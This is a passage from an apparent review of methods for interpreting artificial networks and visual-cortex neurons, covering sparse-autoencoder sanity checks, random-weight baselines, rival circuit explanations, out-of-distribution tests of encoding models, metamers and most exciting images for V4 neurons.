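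Olah's argument is weaker on how much a preferred image establishes, because something can raise a unit's activation without being necessary for it. He argues that everything in a feature visualization is there because it made the unit fire more, apart from effects of the penalty. If the image shows a complete dog's head, he says, the unit must be detecting one. A viewer who applied this rule to the fur unit's first optimized image, which had eyes, would have been wrong.

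### Systems with a known answer

Artificial systems also allow controls that brains don't. Researchers can try a method on a system whose workings they already know, as Ponce and colleagues did when they ran their image search on CaffeNet.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried several standard neuroscience methods on the chip that ran early Atari games. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its switching transistors, with complete wiring and no noise, so they had most of the advantages on Olah's list. Engineers also know exactly how the chip works.

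"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the results of disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and the pattern probably wouldn't carry over to other games, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them are specifically for Donkey Kong.

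Jonas and Kording also measured selectivity. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. They suspect the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

Defenders of ablation could answer that this chip is an unfair test. It is a general-purpose machine, so its transistors do the same jobs whatever program is running, while Bau and colleagues found units that matter for particular kinds of scene. Jonas and Kording themselves think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Still, their results were misleading even though their recordings and lesions were perfect.

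Researchers can also build the known answer into artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this to find out whether sparse autoencoders recover the directions that a layer's activations are made of. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and created each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, with the correct number of directions and the correct number active at a time. Two scores show how well this worked:

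explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

recovery of fᵢ = the largest value of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) over all j

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is a true direction, and the dⱼ are the directions the autoencoder learned. Researchers can compute explained variance for any network, and often do, but they can compute recovery only when they know the true directions.

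When every direction was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. It is understandable that they missed the rarest directions, which could appear as seldom as once in 300,000 samples, but the explained variance did not show how many directions were missing.

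Lindsay has doubts about known answers. Someone who knows the answer may steer the analysis toward it without noticing, and clean artificial data favors methods that find the kind of simple mechanism people already expect. She would rather test methods on ordinary trained networks, which nobody understands in advance. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis, then run an experiment to check it. She grades the outcome on four levels:

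1. The method gives no interpretable result.
2. The result offers some intuition but doesn't suggest a specific experiment.
3. The result suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the result.

For example, a method might split the activity of a digit-reading network into a part that reflects the digit and a part that reflects noise in the image. The method reaches the third level because the split suggests that removing the noise part should help the network read digits. If it does, the method reaches the fourth level. Lindsay also wants researchers to decide beforehand which methods and networks they will test, and to report every result.

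Her proposal concerns the tools of neuroscience, but the same grades would work for claims about units. A preferred image that seems to show fur reaches the third level, since it suggests which photographs to try, and researchers often take it no further. But her objection to known answers applies mainly to successes. When a method fails even though the researchers know the answer, as most of the autoencoders did, their knowledge can't explain the failure.

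### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for a similar check on networks, in which researchers apply their method to the same architecture with random weights and see whether the trained network gives a clearly different result. The paper shows why this check is needed using BERT, a language model, with its weights randomized. Some patterns in its activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activity with some success.

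Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another was the model before training. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared.

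The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature after reading passages where the feature was active, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control with random word vectors stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models.

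The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern of activity, so a feature can track the word "tasks", and a description that mentions tasks will score well. The description just isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

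Here pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word, and 3 for one that responds equally to eight words. In the trained models, H rose from the early layers to the later ones. It was generally lower in the randomized models, whose features didn't become more complex in later layers.

Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. In one, description scores distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders learn something from trained language models, not that they learn nothing.

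Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B but kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. They did not randomize the language model itself.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
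| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row measures whether editing features changes the intended fact and leaves other facts alone. The partly random autoencoders did just as well on this test, which should worry people who trust interventions. A successful edit therefore needs a random baseline as much as a convincing description does.

However, one of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because training can turn each direction until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) can therefore be learned, which allows a lot of learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Similar scores from an autoencoder with completely frozen directions would be stronger evidence.

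A random network could also help check what people learn from preferred images. A researcher could randomize the weights, compute new images for the same units, and give people both the original and new images in the prediction task that Borowski and colleagues used. If people did about equally well with both sets, their success with the trained network would be poor evidence that they had understood something the network had learned.

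### Retrained copies

Researchers can train the same network again from different random starting weights and change nothing else. Neuroscience has no good equivalent. A second monkey differs from the first in its genes and in what it has seen, so when the two give different results, it is hard to say why.

A claim needs this control if it is about networks in general. "Networks trained on photographs learn to detect fur" has to be tested on separately trained copies, while "this unit detects fur" can be tested on one network. For the general claim, the researcher would have to search the whole layer in each copy for a unit with the right selectivity, since there is no reason to expect channel 447 in one copy to match channel 447 in another.

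Researchers can also retrain a sparse autoencoder without changing the network it is applied to. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier findings that sparse autoencoders are highly sensitive to their random starting values. If a feature appears in one training run but not in the next on the same network, it may come from the autoencoder more than from the network.

### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

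*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar". A bigger problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. If so, researchers can't tell which one is right even with complete access to the network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough for them to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways, such as:

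(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Someone who wants to explain the network would like to know which method it uses and which units carry it out.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly without the rest. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

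They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that could hold its intermediate values. To test each match causally, they replaced a unit's activation with its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked that the network and the algorithm gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

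The totals probably make the problem look worse than it is, because many of the explanations may be close variants, such as circuits that differ by one connection. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network.

The result also held when Méloux and colleagues trained many more networks from different random starts, with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In the search that started from algorithms, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction leveled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

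All these networks are tiny compared with the ones people care about, and large networks that learn many tasks may have fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so should show why the problem would disappear in such networks.

They leave open how much it matters that rival explanations can pass the same test. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can likewise use any explanation that works. But interpretability researchers often claim to have found the mechanism a network uses, and passing a test that a rival explanation also passes isn't enough to support that claim. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

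Full access to a network at least makes it easy to compare rival descriptions of a unit, since a researcher can search millions of photographs for the ones for which the descriptions predict different responses.

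## Does accuracy on new natural images carry over to synthesized ones?

Two rival explanations of a unit may predict different responses to only a few photographs out of millions. If nearly every photograph that shows fur also shows whiskers, a unit that detects fur will be hard to tell from one that detects whiskers. A synthesized image can show one without the other. But synthesized images differ from the photographs that researchers use to build and score their models, so a model that is accurate on photographs may be wrong about synthesized images.

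### Easy and hard held-out tests

"Held-out" only means that nobody used the inputs to build the model or explanation. It covers tests of very different difficulty:

| Held-out inputs | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| More photographs from the same collection | The model predicts responses to photographs of that kind |
| A new class of stimulus, such as moving dots | Its accuracy doesn't depend entirely on what photographs have in common |
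| Images optimized against the model | It is accurate even where a search is likely to find its errors |
| Images on which two models disagree | It is closer to the truth than that particular rival |

Researchers call inputs "out-of-distribution" if they differ in kind from the ones used to fit the model. Optimized images are especially hard because the search tends to exploit the model's errors. The order in the table is only rough, though, since a model can outperform a poor alternative and still be poor itself.

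The difficulty also depends on the task. Driving neurons past their usual maximum, as the V4 model did in 2019, takes less accuracy than predicting a whole set of responses to optimized images, as the mouse V1 model did.

### How two models can tie on photographs

Suppose a neuron responds in some unknown way to curved edges and dots. We measure how much of each an image contains on a scale from 0 to 1. Model A predicts 40 spikes per second times the amount of curves, and model B predicts 40 times the amount of dots. The numbers here are made up:

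| Image | Curves | Dots | A predicts | B predicts | Neuron's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Photograph 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Photograph 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Optimized for A | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| Optimized for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 3 |

Both models' predictions correlate with the neuron's firing rate at 0.95 on the four photographs, because photographs with more curves also have more dots. The search can use only a limited amount of contrast, so it puts all of it into curves for A and all of it into dots for B. On the two optimized images, A's predictions are off by 2 and 3 spikes per second, and B's are off by 38 and 37.

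Even a perfect score on the photographs wouldn't have been enough. The average of the two models correctly predicts 6, 6, 18 and 18 for the photographs, but it also predicts 20 for both optimized images. More photographs would help only if some had curves without dots or dots without curves.

Real models can tie in this way too. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, compared models whose scores for the same V4 neuron differed by at most 2%, and found that the models' predictions for individual images often differed widely.

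Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, found a similar tie between two digital twins of mouse V1, whose predictions correlated with held-out recordings at 0.527 and 0.533. They then trained a simple classifier on each twin's internal activity to identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. The classifier was right 78% of the time with one twin and 61% with the other, where chance was 12.5%. This doesn't show which twin is more like the mouse, because nobody compared them with the neurons' own responses to the stripes. Across all eight twins in the study, better predictors of neural activity tended to support better classifiers, so the usual score is informative, but twins with nearly equal scores can still differ considerably.

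### Evidence that accuracy carries over

The digital twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* predicted responses to several new classes of stimulus well. The researchers trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, with about 66,000 neurons in total. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video from each.

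They tested the model on new natural videos and on five other kinds of stimulus: photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns, and fields of random dots drifting in a common direction. They had not trained any part of it on these five.

With less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median normalized correlation on natural videos passed 0.65 in all four mice. With 16 minutes, it passed 0.55 on the striped patches. Models trained only on the new mouse needed more than an hour of video to reach either level. Some failures on new stimuli may therefore come from too little data rather than a flaw in the general approach.

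The researchers also tested whether the model could replace a classic experiment. They measured the preferred orientation of about 30,000 neurons in three mice, once from recordings and once from the model. The two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons that the model rated most selective, and by 7 degrees for the most selective 43%. Both results are much better than chance, since random guesses would typically be off by 45 degrees, but they leave out the less selective majority of neurons.

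None of these stimuli were designed to exploit the model's mistakes. Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *It takes neurons to understand neurons*, did test images optimized with a model. They took the activity that an image evoked in a mouse and searched for a new image that their encoding model predicted would evoke the same activity. When shown to mice, these new images reproduced the original activity more closely than images from other decoding methods did. This is a demanding test because the image has to match a whole pattern of activity, including which neurons stay quiet. But an image can do better than those from other methods and still not match the original activity closely.

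### Evidence that it often doesn't

Bashivan, who led the 2019 V4 experiment, and Ren later tested how well such models transfer. They used recordings from three macaques that had seen two kinds of images: computer-rendered objects on photographic backgrounds, and abstract patterns synthesized by optimization. They fitted models based on 38 networks to the object images. The models scored between 0.68 and 0.84 on new object images, but only between 0.35 and 0.61 on the synthesized ones.

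For a model based on ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.6 for 85% of neurons on object images and for 38% on synthesized images. It was below 0.4 for none of the neurons on object images and for 40% on synthesized images.

When Ren and Bashivan fitted the model to the synthesized images instead, it predicted responses to new synthesized images fairly well and to object images hardly at all. So synthesized images aren't just harder to predict, and the network had features that worked for either kind of image. But the weights the model learned from one kind didn't work for the other. We would expect this if each set of images leaves some of the weights undetermined, as the photographs do in the example with curves and dots.

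Willeke and colleagues built a V4 model that scored about equally on natural and synthesized images, so the gap isn't inevitable. But Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, found large drops in accuracy even among photographs. They recorded seven monkeys' neural responses, mostly in IT, to 8,233 photographs. They sorted the photographs by a simple property such as color saturation, fitted models to the lower three quarters and tested them on the top quarter.

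The models' scores fell to between 20% and 66% of their values on a random quarter of the photographs. These scores are squared correlations, which make the drop look larger, since a fall to 20% in the squared correlation is a fall to about 45% in the correlation. Some of the drop may also occur because photographs chosen to be alike evoke more similar responses, leaving less variation to predict. But the models did worse the further the test photographs were from their nearest neighbors in the fitting set, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the drop.

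*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in people. The eight participants had already viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner that estimates brain activity from blood flow. They then viewed 284 other images, mostly noise patterns, single words, spirals and altered photographs. Models fitted to the photographs were less accurate on the new images throughout the visual cortex.

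The new images also separated models that were close on photographs. On photographs, a model based on AlexNet was better in some brain areas and one based on a vision transformer was better in others, by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the new images, the transformer-based model was better in both lower and higher visual areas, by up to 25 points. Some of the models' higher accuracy on photographs came from testing them on the same scanning sessions that the researchers had used to fit them. With separate sessions, the average score on photographs fell by 6.5 points, and the score on the new images barely changed.

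Gifford and colleagues also compared two copies of ResNet-50, one trained with labeled photographs and one trained without labels by a method called MoCo. The MoCo copy predicted responses to the new images better. Ren and Bashivan found the same advantage for MoCo on synthesized images in monkeys, but none on object images. Researchers who scored models only on ordinary images would have missed MoCo's advantage in both species.

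Why the mouse model transferred so much better than these others is unclear. Its core was trained on recordings of neurons, while most of the other models used a fixed network trained for another purpose and fitted only a weighted sum of its features. But the studies also used different species, brain areas, stimuli and scores, and any of these differences could be responsible.

### Images that set two models against each other

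If two models make nearly the same predictions for photographs, testing them on more photographs is an inefficient way to choose between them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) instead synthesized images on which image-classification networks disagree, and used them to test which networks best predict what people see.

Suppose we want an image that model A calls a 7 and model B calls a 3. Let p_A(7) be the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7, and so on. The image's score is

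c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise this score. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if each model is confident in its own answer and rates the other's as unlikely. If the four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the score is 0.80, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75.

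At least one of the models must then be wrong about how people see the image, and the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which one. The same method would work for encoding models of a neuron. Researchers could search for an image for which A predicts a high firing rate and B a low one, then show it to the animal. Both models could be wrong, for example if the neuron fires at a rate in between.

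In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The researchers tested how well nine models predicted these ratings. Images synthesized to make two standard classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both classifiers. The model that best predicted the ratings overall had learned what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart. But on the ordinary digits, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than this model.

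The ranking also changed in a second experiment, which used small photographs of objects and animals. A model that combined both kinds of learning was best overall, but a standard classifier was best on the ordinary photographs. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, which here reflects how much people's judgments differ from one another.

These rankings depend on the mix of images. A model that does badly on 720 images chosen to be difficult may rarely make mistakes in everyday use. Accuracy on ordinary photographs may be what matters to someone who needs to classify them, but it isn't enough to show that a model sees as people do.

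### Images that a model can't tell apart

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same shade of yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, where a model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some layer.

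To make one, the researchers recorded the layer's activations for the photograph, a(x₀). They then started from random noise and changed the pixels to minimize

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the layer's activations for the new image. In a network that passes information only forward, a match at one layer means that all later layers match too. So if the photograph shows an elephant and the network recognizes it, the network will also call the metamer an elephant. The researchers discarded any image that failed this check or matched poorly.

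They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could usually recognize the metamers made from early layers, but they did little better than chance on those made from the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. The networks tested included the two then ranked first and second on a benchmark for predicting brain responses.

Across 26 vision models, those that predicted brain responses better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. But the models' scores on the brain benchmark were all fairly similar, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its metamers easier to recognize, and in Ren and Bashivan's study such training tended to improve predictions for synthesized images. However, more resistance did not reliably lead to better results in either study.

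Unlike a preferred image, a metamer shows which differences a model ignores. If people see an elephant in one image and static in the other, the model ignores differences that matter to human vision. But people's answers are only indirect evidence about any particular neuron, which might respond equally to both images. As Feather and colleagues point out, passing the test also means little by itself. A model that copied the image would pass, since its only metamer would be the original image.

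Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used metamers to compare encoding models. They built models from 80 networks in 15 families and fitted them to recordings of responses to photographs from the same eight people that Gifford and colleagues studied. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to keep the predictions of one whole family unchanged.

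On their scale, 0 means the predicted responses to the metamer and the photograph are identical, and 1 is the average difference between the predicted responses to two unrelated photographs. Metamers averaged 0.09 on models from the family they were made for and 0.41 on models from other families. So models fitted to the same recordings make considerably different predictions about which images evoke the same response, and some of them must be wrong. Nobody has yet shown these images to people in a scanner to find out which. The images were synthesized from noise and don't look natural, so the predictions could differ less for more realistic ones.

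### How good is good enough?

Even on a hard test, someone has to decide what score counts as a pass. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the difference between individual brains as the standard. They define two sets of distances:

D_brains = { d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) } for all pairs of different animals

D_model = { d(X_m, Xᵢ) } for all animals

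Here Xᵢ is the activity recorded from animal i, X_m is the model's activity for the same stimuli, and d is any measure of how different they are. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets, and the model is not systematically farther from the animals than they are from one another. A complete model of an organism would also have to match the organism's behavior.

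By this standard, the best models nearly pass some popular tests. Feather, Khosla and colleagues report that on common vision benchmarks, models predict responses about 90% as well as one animal's brain predicts another's. They conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on old ones. Synthesized images would be good material for new benchmarks because models behave so differently on them.

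The NeuroAI Turing Test is too easy to pass when there are few animals. Three animals give three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. Even if every model distance is larger than every brain distance, a standard two-sided rank test gives p = 0.1, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Passing then depends on the second condition, but the proposal doesn't specify how much larger the model's distances may be. Users also choose the stimuli and distance measure, so a claim that a model passed means little unless it includes both.

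To settle whether accuracy carries over, researchers would have to run all the tests on the same neurons. They could fit several kinds of models to the same recordings, including one with a core trained on neural recordings and one with a fixed image classifier. They would then show the animals new photographs, simple patterns, images optimized against each model, and images on which the best models disagree, with enough repeats to calculate a noise ceiling for each type of image. If the normalized scores stayed about equal across image types for one kind of model and fell for the others, we would know that whether accuracy carries over depends on how the model was built. If they fell for every kind of model, scores on photographs would be a poor guide to any current model's accuracy on other images.

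### Harder tests for explanations of artificial units

Researchers usually score an explanation of an artificial unit on inputs from the same collection they used to find the explanation. This is the easiest test in the table. Passing it is enough to claim that the explanation predicts the unit's activation on typical photographs, but not that it describes what the unit computes.

The harder tests are much cheaper for a unit than for a neuron. Golan and colleagues needed two models because they couldn't ask a person about every image during the search. A unit's activation is available at every step, so one can search directly for images on which the explanation fails:

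x* = arg max |f(x) − e(x)|

Here f(x) is the unit's activation and e(x) is the activation the explanation predicts. If the unit is supposed to detect fur, this search might find an image full of fur that doesn't activate it, or one without fur that activates it strongly.

The search requires an explanation precise enough to give a number for any image. If that number comes from a second network that measures fur, the search may fool that network and reveal nothing about the unit. Because image networks have adversarial examples, almost any simple explanation will probably fail on some image that looks like static, so it would be unreasonable to reject an explanation after a single failure. It is more useful to restrict the search to realistic images first, then loosen the restriction step by step and report where the explanation starts to fail.

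## Does the image reflect the neuron or the model that made it?

Even when an image strongly excites a real neuron, its appearance depends partly on the penalty or generator and on the encoding model that guided the search. This is a particular problem when researchers compare MEIs with feature visualizations and conclude that brains and artificial networks detect similar things, because researchers often use an artificial network to make both.

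### How a resemblance can be built in

Many encoding models borrow a fixed core from a network that somebody trained to name objects in photographs. Apart from the constant and the output curve, the predicted response is then a weighted sum of that network's channels:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ₁(x) is the activation of channel 1 at the neuron's position, and w₁ is the neuron's weight for it. Gradient ascent then changes the image in the direction

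∂f/∂x = w₁ ∂φ₁/∂x + w₂ ∂φ₂/∂x + …

Without its weight, each term on the right is the step the program would take to visualize one channel alone. An MEI from such a model is therefore a feature visualization of a mixture of channels. If all the weight is on one channel, the MEI is that channel's feature visualization.

The recordings determine the weights, so the MEI still contains information about the neuron. But the weights can only combine features that the network has. If the neuron responds to a feature the network lacks, the MEI will show the closest available substitute.

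A trial-and-error search on the neuron itself avoids the encoding model but may still use an artificial network to generate the images. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator in some of these searches was trained to turn the activations of one layer of the classifier CaffeNet back into images.

### A thousand V4 neurons and one network

Willeke and colleagues, in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, used a borrowed core to study 1,244 neurons in two macaques. In each session they lowered a 32-contact probe through most of the depth of V4 and showed the monkey 9,000 to 12,000 grayscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. The 2019 V4 experiment had recorded from sites that probably mixed signals from several neurons, which might have explained its complicated images. Willeke and colleagues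 separated the spikes of individual neurons and still got complicated images.

Their core was a ResNet-50 trained to name objects and resist adversarial examples. Its predictions for 75 test photographs had a mean correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' averaged responses, and noise explains little of the gap from a perfect correlation. The monkeys saw each test photograph at least 40 times, and the image accounted for an average of about a third of the variance in a neuron's individual responses. Noise would limit even a perfect model of such a neuron to a correlation of about 0.98, so a correlation of 0.43 means the model captures only about a fifth of the neuron's explainable variance.

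The researchers had to finish the closed-loop test within a day, before they lost track of the neurons. They recorded responses to several thousand photographs, trained the models in minutes, and computed MEIs for the six neurons that the models predicted best. They compared each MEI with seven matched crops like those in the 2019 mouse experiment, choosing the best from 5,000 new photographs, and showed the monkey all 48 images. Across 24 sessions they found 82 neurons again by the shape of their spikes, but excluded 27 whose responses to repeated photographs had changed too much. The remaining 55 all came from one monkey.

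On average, these neurons responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to the matched crops or to MEIs made for other neurons. The model's predictions correlated with the responses at 0.61, both for ordinary test photographs and for the closed-loop images. This is limited evidence that accuracy carries over to synthesized images, because 42 of the 48 closed-loop images in each session were crops of photographs. The correlation also varied more between neurons for the closed-loop images, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the test photographs, so the model may have predicted some neurons' responses to them quite badly.

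The researchers then looked for groups among the 889 neurons whose correlation was above 0.3. They computed 50 MEIs per neuron from different random starts and kept those whose predicted response was at least 90% of the highest. Images for the same neuron usually showed the same feature at different angles, sizes or positions. A second network placed similar images close together on a map, and a clustering program found 17 groups on the map, including fur-like textures, grids and shapes resembling eyes.

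These groups resembled the categories other researchers had used to sort feature visualizations from InceptionV1. Willeke and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share encoding strategies. They also found that neurons along the same probe tended to have similar MEIs. When 25 lab members compared nine images from one session with nine from various sessions, they picked the single-session set as more uniform 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

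### What the closed-loop test answers

The journal eLife published this study with two reviews, and the researchers have not revised that version. Both reviewers object that it uses only one architecture. One calls the comparison with artificial networks "a bit circular", and the other asks, "is ResNet just re-stating what it already knows?" They want the analysis repeated with other models, such as vision transformers and networks trained without labels. The second reviewer also wants to know which groups ResNet-50 contains before anyone fits it to neurons.

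The closed-loop result answers part of this objection. All the MEIs in a session came from the same core, so they share its biases. If the images reflected only those biases, a neuron would respond about equally to its own MEI and to the others. It responded more to its own, so the image must contain something specific to that neuron.

However, the test doesn't show that the 17 groups exist in V4. The researchers assigned 828 neurons to groups but tested images on only 55, and their methods section seems to count those 55 separately. They also checked the groups by comparing which neurons each image should excite, but the same ResNet model predicted those responses. The resemblance to InceptionV1 could also arise because both networks learned from the same kind of photographs.

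The first reviewer points out that the closed-loop sample is small. Fifty-five neurons are enough to show that MEIs beat the crops on average, but the researchers chose neurons that the model predicted unusually well, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.43. For a more typical neuron, the MEI may reflect the model more and the neuron less.

The second reviewer raises another possible explanation for the similarity along each probe. The contacts share electrical connections, which could make the recorded neurons look more alike than they are.

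A control would show how much of the resemblance to artificial networks comes from the model used to make the images. Researchers could give ResNet-50 random readout weights, compute MEIs for these simulated neurons, and sort them the same way. If the same groups appeared, they would come from ResNet-50 rather than from the real neurons.

Willeke and colleagues also mention a prediction that would make a good test: some V4 neurons should respond to boundaries between colors, as the similar-looking InceptionV1 units do. The monkeys saw only grayscale photographs, so if the prediction held, fitting a model to those recordings couldn't have produced the match.

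### A second model of the same neurons

Some of the same researchers had already built a quite different model. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) trained a small network from scratch on the responses of the 1,244 neurons, so it had never been trained to recognize objects. This network, which they call the attention model, can change its readout position from image to image, because attention can move the receptive fields of V4 neurons.

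The attention model predicted responses to test photographs 12% better than the ResNet model. It also predicted the real neurons' responses to the closed-loop images better, even though the ResNet model had made or selected those images. This is decent evidence that the success of these images doesn't depend on something peculiar to ResNet-50.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues then computed new MEIs with both models. The preferred feature was usually the same, as far as they could judge by eye, but the attention model's images were about 10% smaller. The models agreed less about how strongly the images would excite the neurons. These are the average predicted responses for 90 neurons:

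| Model used to make the image | Method | Response predicted by ResNet model | Response predicted by attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Gradient ascent | 11.43 | 5.51 |
| Attention | Gradient ascent | 4.42 | 7.59 |
| ResNet | Diffusion | 11.76 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Diffusion | 5.50 | 10.56 |

The two columns may be on different scales, so only values within a column can be compared fairly. For images made with gradient ascent, the ResNet model predicts that the attention model's images will evoke only 39% as much activity as its own. The attention model predicts that the ResNet model's images will evoke 73% as much activity as its own. An image that one model predicts will strongly activate a neuron can thus get a much weaker prediction from another model fitted to the same recordings. When the same type of model made and scored the images, the researchers used separately trained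 copies, so errors peculiar to one copy can't explain the gap.

The diffusion images come from a network trained to turn noise into photographs by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the researchers also push the image toward a higher predicted response:

change to the image = d(x) + λ·n(x)

Here d(x) is the change that removes noise, n(x) is the change that raises the predicted response, and λ sets how much weight n(x) gets. As λ increases, the result looks less like an ordinary photograph and more like an MEI. The same neuron can therefore have a range of preferred images, depending on the λ that the researchers choose.

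Diffusion images scored higher than gradient-ascent images when tested on a model that wasn't used to make them. The researchers expect diffusion images to drive real neurons at least as well as gradient-ascent images do, but they tested them only on models. Diffusion also made the two models' images look more alike. It may have removed each model's quirks and kept the features the neuron responds to most, but some of the similarity may come from the diffusion network itself, since all the images passed through it.

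### Compact models and half a million photographs

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) shrank a 60-million-parameter model of V4 about 5,000-fold. The large model passes ResNet-50's features through many small networks. For each neuron, the researchers trained a much smaller network to reproduce the large model's predictions for 12 million photographs, and removed the filters that contributed little.

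According to Cowley and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the compact models typically explain 55% of the explainable variance, compared with 60% for the large model and 45% for ResNet-50 with a simple readout. The compact models aren't independent of ResNet-50, since they learned from a model that uses its features. But each has only about 150 filters, so the researchers could work out why an image contains what it does.

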